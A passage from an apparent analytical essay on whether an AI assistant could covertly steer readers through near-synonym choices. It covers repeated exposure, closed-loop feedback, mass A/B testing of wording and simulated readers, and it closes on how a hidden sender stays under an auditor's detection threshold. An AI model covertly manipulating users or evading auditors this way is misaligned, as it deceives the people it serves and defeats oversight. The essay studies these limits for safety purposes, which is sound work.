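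Simchon and colleagues calculate that a perfect match, compared with a typical mismatch, could move roughly 2,500 more people in 100,000 past the midpoint of the persuasiveness scale. The participants only rated the ads, and a reader can find an ad persuasive without changing her mind. If those people also changed their votes, the effect would matter in a close election. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that pop-up warnings did not remove the benefit of matching.

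*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments in which GPT-4.5 and human writers composed short appeals for cancer charities, fitting the tone, language and message to one of 24 combinations of age, sex, politics and religiosity. Readers could divide a 10-cent bonus between themselves and six charities. In the first experiment, fitted appeals raised no more than generic ones. In the second, fitted appeals received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic appeals and 11.0% for appeals fitted to the wrong profile.

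In the second experiment, readers rated GPT-4.5's fitted appeals about as persuasive as its generic ones (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7), but they rated its misfitted appeals about 0.4 points lower, at 4.55. If donations had followed the same pattern, even a steerer who sorted readers fairly accurately would have done best to send everyone the generic appeal.

None of these experiments confined the writer to near-synonyms. Salvi and colleagues did check whether personal data had changed GPT-4's language in the debates, and found hardly any difference on measures such as emotional tone and pronoun use. If the data made GPT-4 more persuasive, the reason was probably its choice of arguments.

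### Conversation histories and heart rates

An assistant that has talked with someone for years would know much more about her than her age and political party. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested a short version of such a history. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day discussing relationship problems with an AI model. The model received summaries of the earlier conversations for one group, a profile from a long questionnaire for another, and no personal information for the third.

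On the first day, people in both personalized groups were less inclined to take the advice than those in the third group (d ≈ 0.4). The model with a memory had nothing stored in it yet, so its instructions to personalize may have been the cause. People felt closer to the AI as the days went by, but a memory or profile did not speed this up. In a final task, people whose model had a memory accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions (d = 0.17), but no more of its impossible ones.

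The models in this study were giving advice, not arguing for a position. Five conversations are also a poor guide to the effect of five years of them. No one seems to have tested whether a very long history makes an AI more persuasive, let alone whether it helps the AI choose between synonyms, so a large effect remains possible.

Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) propose in *Playing with the dials of belief* that memory and personalization can also lead users to give more weight to an AI system's statements. This would help an open persuader more than a lexical steerer, which makes no extra statements for the reader to trust.

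Data from the body could reveal some of the moment-to-moment variation that a profile misses. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset while a chatbot argued against their opinions. In half the conversations, the chatbot received data on their heart rate and pupil size after each reply. People moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and in 12 of 46 without.

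This is a large difference, but the data may not explain all of it. Along with the data, the chatbot received instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. It also asked fewer questions, with a question mark in 68% of its replies instead of 92%. The size of the effect is very uncertain because there were only 24 participants.

### What the reader still doesn't know

Suppose a future assistant could predict exactly how every resident would react to every synonym. Premise P3 of the precision objection, that the steerer can't predict the differences between readers, would then be false. The assistant could turn both councillors against the library plan, provided some available word moved each of them far enough.

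The assistant would still have trouble organizing the sit-in, because even if it knows which word will irritate a resident most, she has no code for reading instructions in that word. Dividing a plan into parts has the same problem. The assistant may know which resident owns a van and which wording will annoy him, but he can't work out from his annoyance that he should park outside the library at seven.

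A long history with a reader could help with bandwidth in one way, by revealing words that have a special meaning for that reader alone. Suppose a resident once told her assistant about a sit-in she joined as a student, in a building called the Annexe. If the assistant now calls the library's new wing "the annexe" instead of "the extension", the word might remind her of the sit-in and could suggest an act to her because she already associates it with one. Nobody else would see any difference in what the text claims.

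She might just as easily think fondly of her student days. Even if she thought of occupying the library, she would not know from the word which day or hour to come. The other thirty-nine residents have different memories, so the assistant would have to find a separate word for each, and none of them would learn that the others were coming.

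## Many small exposures over time

Even if one subtle change in wording barely affects a reader, someone trying to steer that reader could make thousands of such changes. A person who uses an assistant at work may read hundreds of its sentences a day for years, whereas most experiments on wording exposed each participant to a changed word in a single session. If the effects of repeated exposure add up, those experiments are a poor guide to the total effect on the reader.

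### The case for repetition

Take a cue as weak as the faintest image patterns, which people's choices matched 52% of the time. Suppose every exposure leaves an undecided councillor leaning slightly for or against the library plan, 52% of these leanings go the steerer's way, and she finally votes with the majority of them. After n exposures, the intended leanings outnumber the others by 0.04n on average, while chance variation in this lead is only about √n. The average lead is therefore 0.04√n times the chance variation. The steerer can be 95% sure of a majority once this ratio reaches 1.645, so

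n ≈ (1.645 / 0.04)² ≈ 1,700.

After 100 exposures, she votes as intended 66% of the time. After 3,400, she does so 99% of the time.

Heavy users may well meet that many cues. Someone who reads 200 sentences a day, with two cues in each, would meet 1,700 cues in less than five days. Someone who reads ten answers a day, with one cue in each, would take just under six months. The councillor doesn't need a code either, because the effects of the cues add up in her attitude. But their total effect determines only one bit, while the library instruction contains 25.

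The calculation assumes that the errors in her responses are independent and that old exposures count as much as new ones, but neither assumption is likely to be true.

### Errors that do not average out

A reader's departure from the average response has a part that stays the same and a part that changes from one exposure to the next:

response of reader i to exposure t = c + uᵢ + eᵢₜ

Here c is still the audience's average response, uᵢ is now only the fixed part of reader i's departure from it, and eᵢₜ is noise that changes with each exposure, such as her mood or what she has just read. Over T exposures, the noise in her average response shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, but uᵢ doesn't shrink. If "shut" sounds decisive to a resident and makes her like the plan better, a thousand repetitions only make that reaction more certain.

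The next table shows how much this matters. The average is still 52%, but each reader has her own rate of leaning the intended way, and these rates follow a bell curve. The percentages are the chance that a randomly chosen reader leans the intended way most of the time.

| Standard deviation of readers' own rates | After 1,700 exposures | With unlimited exposures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 pp | 95% | 100% |
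| 1 pp | 90% | 98% |
| 2 pp | 80% | 84% |
| 5 pp | 65% | 66% |

No one seems to have measured this spread for near-synonyms. A rough analogue is *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), in which 770 Italian adults talked to an AI model once a week for four weeks and rated how much each conversation had changed their opinion. The participants' measured traits and features of the conversations explained 17% of the variation in these ratings. Adding a constant tendency for each person raised this to 55%. So much of the variation came from stable differences between people, most of which the measured traits did not predict. Some of these differences may only reflect how people use rating scales, since some people choose high numbers whatever the question.

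Fresh noise can also affect many cues at once. If a bad mood affects how a resident reads everything on a given day, that day's 400 cues share one error and together are worth little more than a single cue. In the extreme case, the steerer would need 1,700 days instead of 1,700 cues, which is more than four and a half years.

### How effects fade

Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from one of their experiments on political conversation after a month. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect on their opinions remained. Suppose that the effects of wording fade equally fast. If each month's reading moves a resident's opinion by d, and a share r of her earlier shift survives each month, then her total shift x follows

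xₜ₊₁ = r × xₜ + d.

This is a leaky sum. It stops growing when the amount lost each month equals the amount added, which happens at

d / (1 − r).

With r = 0.4 and d = 1 pp, her opinion has shifted by 1 pp after the first month's push, 1.4 pp after the second and 1.56 pp after the third, and the shift levels off near 1.7 pp. Without the leak, it would reach 12 pp after a year. With daily pushes that add up to the same monthly amount, the shift levels off at about 1.1 pp, which is what the steerer adds in 33 days. Under these assumptions, ten years of steering shift her opinion hardly more than the last few months alone would.

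Fading also limits how many exposures count towards the councillor's majority. At this rate, her tally is about as reliable as a plain count of the cues from the last 65 days. That is still enough for 95% reliability if she encounters 26 independent cues a day, but with five a day, reliability never exceeds about 77%. Fading is therefore a minor obstacle when the reader is a heavy user and the steerer knows the date of the vote, because the steerer can concentrate the cues in the final two months.

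Exponential decay and a constant push are both assumptions, and newer data count against exponential decay. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed people who had talked with AI or human persuaders 5 to 10 months earlier. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), about 14% of its original size. If only 40% of the effect survived each month, about 1% would have been left after five months and almost nothing after ten. The two follow-ups used different models and participants, so their results don't form a single decay curve, but together they suggest an effect fades quickly at first and then much more slowly.

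This matters for a patient steerer because, if the last 14% of each push never faded, the total would keep growing with each new push. Monthly pushes of 1 pp would add up to about 2.9 pp after one year and 9.6 pp after five. But an effect that lasts ten months isn't necessarily permanent, and the 14% comes from conversations in which the AI made dozens of factual claims. A reader may remember a striking fact much longer than the tone of a synonym affects her.

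How long an effect lasts seems to depend on the kind of message. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025) tested four kinds of argument from a chatbot on subjects such as legal markets for kidneys. Most of the attitude changes lasted a week, but only those from narrative arguments lasted longer. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that effects on moral judgement were still present after about two weeks, although only 47 people were in that follow-up.

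A style's influence may not stay constant either, because people get used to it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to an AI model every weekday for four weeks. Some versions sought a relationship with the user, through humour, displays of emotion and personal disclosures, and others avoided one. In the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points, because participants had tired of those versions and come to like the others more.

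### What changed over several weeks

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes the data from a four-week study, one of the few that followed the same people through repeated conversations about one topic. Each participant discussed climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics with the same model every week, and the models were instructed to point out fallacies in the participant's arguments. Afterwards, participants rated how convinced they still were of their initial arguments.

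Carrillo and colleagues found that participants' convictions hardly moved. People who started out highly convinced rarely became much less so, even after four conversations. Yet many reported that the conversations had changed their opinions to some extent. Perhaps the changes faded between sessions, or perhaps people felt influenced without changing their position. We can't tell from the ratings, partly because the researchers asked whether opinions had changed but not in which direction. The study also had no comparison group without conversations and no later follow-up.

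A longer series of conversations gave a similar result. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to an AI that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it every other day for three weeks. People felt increasingly understood from session to session with both the affirming and the neutral AI. They did not become more certain of their own views, and their mood did not improve. The affirming AI also made people more inclined to seek advice from AI, relative to friends and family, but this difference appeared early and then persisted. That pattern is consistent with either a leaky sum that levels off within days or a single early impression that lasted.

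Kirk and colleagues have the strongest evidence that repetition can change a belief. After four weeks, people who had talked to relationship-seeking versions of an AI scored 4.9 points higher on a scale of belief that AI is really conscious than people who had talked to relationship-avoiding versions. In a separate study where people had a single conversation, the difference a month later was only 0.9 points, which could easily be chance.

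Factors other than repetition could explain why twenty small exposures appeared to achieve what one did not. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one study or the other. The effect of the single conversation also had a month to fade before it was measured, while the daily users had only just stopped. And the relationship-seeking versions sometimes claimed to have lived experiences, a direct claim about the subject of the belief that a steerer limited to word choice could not make.

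### When repetition strengthens belief

People tend to find a statement truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) tested trivia statements shown up to 27 times and found that the more often people saw a statement, the truer it seemed to them.

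The effect can outlast a single session. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, tested 567 people immediately, after a day, after a week and after a month. On a seven-point scale of truth, participants rated repeated statements 4.52 on average and new ones 4.14. The difference appeared at all four intervals but shrank as the delay grew.

This is good evidence that exposures can accumulate, but the people exposed were seeing a repeated claim. Ye and colleagues discuss the view that the effect requires a statement to keep the same meaning each time. An assistant that tells a resident every day that the council will vote on Tuesday may well make her surer that it will. The effect would be the same whether the assistant used "close" or "shut", because both versions contain that claim. The choice of word would matter only if "shut" expressed a judgement of its own that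 she came to believe, and that judgement would be a new claim.

Habits could also counteract fading. Suppose a resident who has turned slightly against the council starts to read more criticism of it and complain about it to friends. If this behaviour adds a share b of her current shift to the steerer's push each month, the leaky sum levels off at d / (1 − r − b). With r = 0.4 and b = 0.4, the ceiling rises from 1.7 to 5 pp, and once b reaches 0.6 there is no ceiling.

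People's attachment to AI shows some signs of such a loop. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people's sadness at the end of conversations rose by 1.9 points a week, mostly in the last week, and those who felt sadder were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. More companionship would give a steerer more exposures, but the trial doesn't show that any view took hold. Habits of wording don't always become entrenched either. "Delve" faded from podcasts, though some other words stayed more common than before.

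The most worrying descriptions of gradual change come from psychiatry. Morrin and colleagues use "epistemic drift" for slow, cumulative shifts in what feels true or plausible to someone during long use of a chatbot. They place it at the mild end of a spectrum that runs to delusions, and report that relatives or colleagues are often the first to notice the change. In their account, the chatbot keeps returning to a theme, mirrors the user's framing and rarely disengages, so the user rehearses an idea far more than they would with other people.

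Morrin and colleagues rely on clinical and media reports combined with theory. Nobody has yet measured how common such drift is, and they acknowledge that heavy chatbot use may sometimes be a symptom of a developing delusion rather than its cause. In some cases, a short break from the chatbot seems to weaken the conviction, as we would expect if the effects of repeated exposure add up but fade over time. In other cases, the belief persists.

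If drift is as common as they suspect, repeated conversation can change people more than four weekly sessions would indicate. But it is still a poor model for steering people with synonyms, because the conversations are full of claims and often strengthen ideas the user already had. A chatbot that amplifies each user's existing suspicions will send a thousand users in many different directions.

### Separating wording from content

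None of these trials isolated word choice. A study that did so over several months would need at least the following:

- Two versions of an assistant that give the same answers with different near-synonyms. Independent readers would have to confirm that each pair of answers contains the same facts, claims and requests. Ibrahim and colleagues did something like the reverse, giving their AIs identical instructions on tone and format and varying only how they responded to people's views.
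- Several doses. Kirk and colleagues adjusted their model's internal activity directly, which let them set its warmth at five strengths. A study of wording could vary how often the assistant uses its preferred word, and randomly assign people to one day, one month or six months of it.
- Changes of wording within each person. If a resident reads "shut" for two months, "close" for two months and then "shut" again, researchers can estimate her fixed reaction to the word separately from the fresh noise.
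- A third version that openly argues for the same view, to show how far content would have moved the same people over the same period.
- Records of what people did, such as signatures or votes, and further surveys for months after the wording returns to normal.

Such a study would have to be large. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, detecting a shift of 1.7 points with 80% probability takes about 3,400 people in each of two groups. Many more might have to enrol. Kirk and colleagues kept 89% of their participants for four weeks, but Carrillo and colleagues got complete data from only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered.

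## Adjusting the words to observed responses

In the calculation about repeated exposure, the steerer needed about 1,700 weak cues to be 95% sure of the undecided councillor's vote. It wrote all of them without checking which way she was leaning. Engineers call this open-loop control. In closed-loop control, a system observes the effects of each action and adjusts the next one, as a thermostat does with heating.

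Suppose the steerer can see the councillor's tally of leanings after every cue, and stops as soon as the leanings it wants outnumber the others by one. Only 52% of cues go its way, so each raises the lead by 0.04 on average. But a lead of one is now enough, and the average number of cues it takes is

1 / 0.04 = 25.

About half of such councillors would need a single cue, and a few would need hundreds.

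The steerer could influence her vote even with words that have no consistent effect. If every cue were equally likely to push her either way, there would be a 92% chance that at some point in the first 100 cues, more had pushed her toward the side the steerer wants than away from it. The steerer could stop there. With this strategy, her vote would carry about 0.6 bits of information about what the steerer wanted.

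For a choice between two options, this answers both objections. The words don't have to carry a message, and the steerer doesn't have to predict her response because it can observe it. However, the example assumes that the steerer can see her opinion perfectly and that nothing else changes it once the cues stop. A real councillor would keep reading the news and talking to voters.

### Feedback and channel capacity

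Feedback does not necessarily let words carry more information. In *The Zero Error Capacity of a Noisy Channel*, Shannon proved that feedback does not raise the capacity of a memoryless channel, in which the noise affecting one symbol doesn't depend on earlier ones. This holds even when the sender learns exactly what the receiver got before sending the next symbol.

The proof tracks how much the receiver knows about the message after each symbol. Feedback lets the sender choose the next symbol based on every error so far. But the channel affects that symbol as it would any other, so on average the symbol can't add more to the receiver's knowledge of the message than the capacity allows. After n symbols, the receiver has learned at most n times the capacity, just as without feedback.

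If a reader's response to each cue did not depend on earlier cues, even an assistant that saw all of a resident's tiny reactions would need about 22,000 cues, each as weak as the faintest image patterns, to convey the 25-bit library instruction. The resident would also need to know the code.

Feedback does make it easier to get close to a channel's capacity. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Channel coding with feedback* describes a channel that garbles 11% of its symbols. Without feedback, a sender needs about 3,000 symbols to reach 90% of capacity, but a sender that can see what has arrived and stop once the message gets through needs about 200.

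People do have memory, and Shannon noted that feedback can raise the capacity of some channels with memory. *The Capacity of the Gaussian Channel with Feedback* (1970) proves that feedback can at most double the capacity of channels whose noise follows a bell curve, even if the noise is correlated over time. If the same limit applied to readers, feedback could cut the 22,000 cues to 11,000 at best.

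Feedback helped much more with the councillor because the steerer was only trying to move her opinion to a certain state, not to tell her anything. This is a control problem, which has a different limit from communication.

### What a bit of observation is worth

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that limit. Let X be the reader's state before the steerer acts, X′ her state afterwards, and S the steerer's choice of words, which may depend on what it has observed about X. Then

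H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; S).

The left side is the reduction in uncertainty about her state. ΔH_open is the largest reduction the steerer could achieve without observing her, from any starting distribution of states. I(X; S) is the information about her state that the steerer gathered and used to choose its words. Each bit of observation can therefore reduce uncertainty about the outcome by at most one extra bit.

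A second proof, by Touchette and Lloyd in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, explains why:

1. Sort readers into groups according to the wording the steerer chooses for them. This sorting reduces the uncertainty about a reader's state by I(X; S) on average.
2. Within a group, everyone gets the same wording, so the steerer does no better there than a blind one would. The wording removes at most ΔH_open more.
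3. Putting the groups back together can't reduce the uncertainty any further.

Suppose a resident is either for or against each of three things: the library plan, the council and protests in general. All eight combinations are equally likely, so the uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The steerer wants her to be against the plan, against the council and in favour of protests. It has three words, each of which reliably reverses one of her views, whichever side she is on.

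The steerer gains nothing from using these words without first observing people's views. Reversing everyone's view of the plan turns supporters into opponents as well as opponents into supporters, so ΔH_open is zero. The next table shows what happens if the steerer first observes some of her views and then reverses those that seem wrong.

| What the steerer observes | Information gathered | Uncertainty left | Chance that all three views end up as intended |
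|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 3 bits | 12.5% |
| One view, perfectly | 1 bit | 2 bits | 25% |
| Two views, perfectly | 2 bits | 1 bit | 50% |
| All three, perfectly | 3 bits | 0 bits | 100% |
| All three, each with 90% accuracy | 1.59 bits | 1.41 bits | 73% |
| All three, each with 52% accuracy | 0.003 bits | 2.997 bits | 14% |

In this example, the uncertainty falls by exactly as many bits as the steerer observes, but it often falls by less. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a guide to the theorem, describes a game in which a player tries to match a random string of five binary digits, and only an exact match changes the result. The best strategy without seeing any digits leaves about 4.9 bits of uncertainty. Seeing two digits reduces this only to about 4.6, while seeing all five reduces it to zero. If only one particular wording affected a given reader, partial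 knowledge of her might be similarly unhelpful.

The bound also applies to how certain the outcome is, not to whether it is the one the steerer wanted. A steerer that saw all three views perfectly, but reversed only the ones that were already right, would be certain to get the opposite of what it wanted.

The bound applies to a single intervention, although *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions analogous results for physical systems that a controller adjusts repeatedly. An assistant can gather new information in every conversation. A resident's messages could easily contain 25 bits about her, so the bound by itself rules out very little.

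Finding words that have the needed effect is harder. The eight-state example assumes a word that reverses each view, and nobody has found near-synonyms with anything like that power. Touchette and Lloyd distinguish a system's observability (whether a controller can tell what state the system is in) from its controllability (whether some action leads from that state to the desired one). The councillor, who is already considering two votes, may be controllable, but a resident who has never thought of a sit-in probably isn't, however well the assistant knows her.

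### Adversaries that learned to steer players

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built "adversaries", systems that pushed people towards chosen behaviour in three simple games. Training an adversary directly on people would have taken too long, so they trained a neural network to imitate human players and trained the adversary against that network. They then tested the adversary on new people.

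In the first game, players repeatedly chose between a left and a right square. After each choice they saw a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary selected which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game, so it could not simply give its target square more rewards.

The adversary was closed-loop. The imitation player kept track of the real player's choices, and the adversary used it to estimate what the person would do next. It tended to put rewards on the target square when the player was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the player was unlikely to choose that one. The 157 players chose the target 70% of the time, rather than the 50% that equal rewards might suggest. If a coin toss had picked the target, each choice would have given about 0.12 bits of information about which square it was,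 roughly 100 times as much as a choice between the faintest image patterns.

In the second game, players had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in 10% of the 350 rounds. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols. It had learned from the imitation player and was open-loop, meaning it received no information about the real player's responses. The 139 players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

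The third game was about trust. In each of ten rounds, a player received 20 units of money and could invest any part of it with the adversary. The investment tripled, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. One adversary, trained to earn as much as possible, faced 209 people. It repaid generously at first to gain their trust, then less and less, and nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. Another adversary, trained to make the final earnings equal, faced 155 people and left a smaller gap in earnings than the random partner did.

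These results show that a system can shape people's choices without giving them any message to decode. In the first game, the adversary had to work within fixed totals, much as a lexical steerer has to work within fixed facts. But the adversaries controlled payments or the sequence of events, which are much stronger tools than synonyms. The players also responded within seconds, dozens or hundreds of times in the longer games, and the system recorded every response.

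### Choosing the most persuasive draft

In their experiments on political conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a "reward model" on how people responded in 56,283 conversations. The model predicted how much each possible reply would change a person's opinion, given the conversation so far. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect.

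This raised the effect on opinions by 2.32 percentage points for two open models from the Llama 3.1 family. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Training the open models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive earlier conversations had no clear effect.

For frontier models, which AI companies had already trained extensively, the reward model added only 0.63 points on average. One study found no gain, and the next found a gain of 0.80 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models may produce more consistent drafts, leaving the reward model with less variation to select from. If so, drafts that differ only in their synonyms would leave it with even less.

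The selected replies contained more factual claims, so wording alone doesn't explain the gain. But for the open models, the increase was only about 1.15 claims per conversation. At the researchers' estimate of 0.3 points per claim, this would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The rest may have come from better claims or arguments, or partly from better wording. The experiment can't separate these, so wording may have had some effect that earlier comparisons of wording and content missed.

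A chatbot can also get feedback without a reward model, by adapting to what the person says. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people rate their options for hypothetical financial or emotional problems before and after discussing them with an AI agent. In the emotional problems, people shifted towards a harmful option in 42.3% of cases when the agent had a hidden aim, and in 12.8% when it was neutral. Giving the agent with the hidden aim a list of psychological tactics made almost no difference.

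Those agents could recommend options and argue for them, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of swapping synonyms. The experiment also had no agent that ignored people's replies, so it didn't measure how much the feedback contributed.

### Testing words on a large audience

A steerer with many users doesn't need to see into anyone's mind. It can give two random groups different wordings and compare how many people in each group act. Suppose that 1.0% of people sign a petition after one wording and 1.1% after the other. By the usual standards, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs about

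(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.010 × 0.990 + 0.011 × 0.989) / 0.001² ≈ 163,000 people.

Few researchers could run such an experiment, but a service with a billion users could run about 3,000 of them at once without including anyone twice. The steerer also doesn't have to meet scientific standards. With only 16,000 people in each group, the better wording would come out ahead about 81% of the time, which is good enough for a system that can correct its mistakes later.

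A steerer that measures the effects of its words can drop the ones that backfire and keep the ones that work, without understanding why they work. This removes one of the main weaknesses of adding up small effects over a population. If premise P3 of the precision objection means that the steerer can't predict the average effect of a word on a large audience, the premise is false for any act that is frequent and recorded.

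Learning how one resident responds is much harder. If she had one chance a day to do something, and a word raised her probability of doing it from 1.0% to 1.1%, the steerer would need about 326,000 days, or almost 900 years, to detect the effect to the same standard. If she gave a response 50% of the time with one word and 52% with another, the steerer would need about 19,600 observations, which would take 2.7 years at 20 a day. The steerer can learn faster by pooling her data with data from similar people, but it then learns about her only indirectly, through the group.

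### An act that happens only once

The steerer has no earlier attempts at the sit-in to learn from, because these forty residents have never occupied this library. If they don't appear on Tuesday, the steerer can't repeat that day with adjusted words.

The steerer could try in other towns first, but it would learn very little from failures. If an attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, its result provides only about 0.00002 bits of information on average, because the steerer already knew that it would almost certainly fail. A thousand failures would look much the same whether the wording was nearly right or hopeless. To improve the wording, the steerer needs results that vary with the quality of the attempt, such as the number of signatures on a petition.

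The steerer might therefore look for partial successes and build up the act in stages. It could watch first whether residents complain about the council more often, then whether they mention protests. Animal trainers use this approach to teach behaviour that an animal would never produce by itself. It could work here if the steerer could observe each stage and make it more likely by changing synonyms.

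But these stages would not set a place and time for the sit-in. Someone would eventually have to propose it, and if the assistant did, it would be making a request.

A contested vote falls between the petition and the sit-in. Like the sit-in, it happens only once, but voters talk about it for weeks beforehand, and an assistant could track what they say. The steerer could use this to correct its wording before the vote, provided that what people say predicts how they will vote.

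### Missing feedback

An assistant has access to what people type, but usually not to what they do afterwards. If it receives a record of only one signature in ten, the recorded signing rates in the two groups fall from 1.0% and 1.1% to 0.10% and 0.11%. Detecting the difference then requires about 1.6 million people in each group, up from about 163,000.

A large service could manage that too. More seriously, the steerer may improve the wrong thing. If residents who read "shut" are more likely to tell the assistant that they signed, the word will seem to produce signatures even if it produces none. Relying on expressed opinions has the same problem, because changes in support poorly predicted changes in signing in the petition experiments.

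Voting illustrates both problems. Official records may show who voted, but a secret ballot hides each person's choice. A steerer could use different wording in different districts and compare the results, but there are far fewer districts than voters, and local news and candidates affect everyone in a district at once.

### Delay and changing readers

Feedback also becomes less useful as it ages. Suppose a resident's opinion fluctuates, and 40% of any departure from her usual view remains after each month, as in the example of fading effects. An observation from a month ago then explains only 0.4² = 16% of the variation in her current opinion, and one from two months ago explains less than 3%. A correction based on old observations may push her in the wrong direction.

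*Control Capacity* (2017) summarizes the data-rate theorems from control theory, which state that a controller must receive information about a system faster than the system generates new uncertainty. If errors grow by a factor of λ at each step, the controller needs at least log₂ λ bits per step to keep them bounded. For errors that double every hour, the minimum is one bit an hour, which is not much for an assistant in constant use.

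The information also has to arrive in time. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that ordinary channel capacity isn't a sufficient measure for this purpose, because it allows a message to become reliable only after a long wait, and the errors keep growing during that wait. For many noisy channels, no controller can make very large errors arbitrarily rare.

These theorems are about systems that move further and further from their target if left alone. Most individual opinions probably don't, but a crowd near a tipping point might. A steerer trying to exploit such a crowd would need to know its current state within minutes, and could not learn that from the previous week's private conversations.

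The steerer's knowledge of words can also go out of date. Use of "delve" in podcasts rose and then fell below its expected level, and people who talked every day to a warm, expressive chatbot gradually tired of it. The steerer can keep testing its words, but then it has to find new effects as fast as old ones disappear.

Some of the changes would come from the steering itself. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a review of research on personalized robots, describes a loop in which a system's behaviour influences its users and the resulting data reinforce its original assumptions. If an assistant infers that a resident dislikes the council and chooses its words to match, she may complain about the council more often. The assistant would then record her complaints as evidence that it had been right about her, even if another approach would have worked better. It can guard against this by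 varying its wording at random, although it would then sometimes use a word that it expects to be worse.

### Simulated readers

A good enough simulation of people could overcome several of these limits. It would respond at once, reveal every simulated act and allow unlimited attempts at an event that can happen only once in reality. The adversaries in the three games learned this way.

In the game with two squares, the adversary got the imitation player to choose the target 76.4% of the time, but real players only 70%. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the difference may be partly because they tested players from a different population than the one they used for training data.

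Training the adversary on the wrong simulation reduces its influence much more. The researchers also trained an adversary on a simple learning algorithm instead of human data. This adversary got the algorithm to choose the target about 73% of the time, but succeeded with the human-like imitation only 58% of the time. The adversary trained on human data succeeded with the algorithm only 55% of the time. Most of the influence therefore depended on having an accurate model of the particular player.

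A steerer would also look for unusual wordings with unusual effects, where a simulation is least reliable. Dezfouli and colleagues explain that an adversary can push a simulated player into situations that never occurred in the training data, where its behaviour may no longer resemble a person's. They propose testing the result on people, adding the new data to the simulation and repeating, a process they expect will often converge. This would still require real trials, but fewer of them.

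*Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a study of language models trained to win over simulated audiences, similarly cautions that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize false information, so a model trained on their feedback might learn to behave differently.

Simulations will probably improve a lot as AI systems do. A very capable system with records of billions of conversations might predict people's reactions far better than the small networks in these games did. It might also find effective wordings that no psychologist would think of. This could make a steerer considerably more effective than the experiments so far suggest at prompting acts that people already have in mind, such as signing or voting.

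For the sit-in, the simulation would have to predict how forty residents react to their own assistants, what they tell each other, and whether each expects the rest to come. Few or no records exist of a group doing such a thing because of a change in synonyms, so the simulation would have to extrapolate from other kinds of behaviour. Even a perfect simulation would only let the steerer search among the available wordings, and perhaps none would work.

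## The cost of staying unnoticed

A steerer that wants to remain covert has to go unnoticed by both readers and auditors. Readers are easier to fool, since hardly any players in the picture game mentioned the chatbot's odd vocabulary. An auditor who collects thousands of answers and counts the words in them is much harder to fool. The auditor might be a journalist, a regulator, a rival company or the AI system's developer.

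### The square-root law

Information theorists have studied how much a sender can transmit before an observer can tell that anything is being sent. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, proved a limit for radio signals hidden in noise. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, presents a similar one for messages hidden in images and other media. Both are called square-root laws because the amount a sender can safely hide grows only with the square root of the material available. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) gives an example in which four times as much material holds only twice as many hidden bits at the same risk. The hidden information per word therefore tends to zero as a text gets longer.

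Ker's simplest case shows why. Suppose a text contains n choices between "close" and "shut", and an innocent writer would settle each by tossing a fair coin. A sender changes m of them to "shut". Half of those would have been "shut" anyway, so the count of "shut" rises by m/2 on average, while chance alone moves it by about √n/2. Counting "shut" will therefore eventually reveal the changes if m grows faster than √n. If m grows more slowly, the excess becomes too small relative to chance variation to detect this way, and Ker proves that no other test would find it reliably either.

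A sender who alters 100 of 10,000 word choices adds 50 uses of "shut", which is no more than chance often produces. With a million choices, the sender can alter only 1,000 at the same risk of being noticed, so the altered share has to fall from 1% to 0.1%. If the sender kept altering 1%, the excess would be 5,000 uses, ten times the chance variation.

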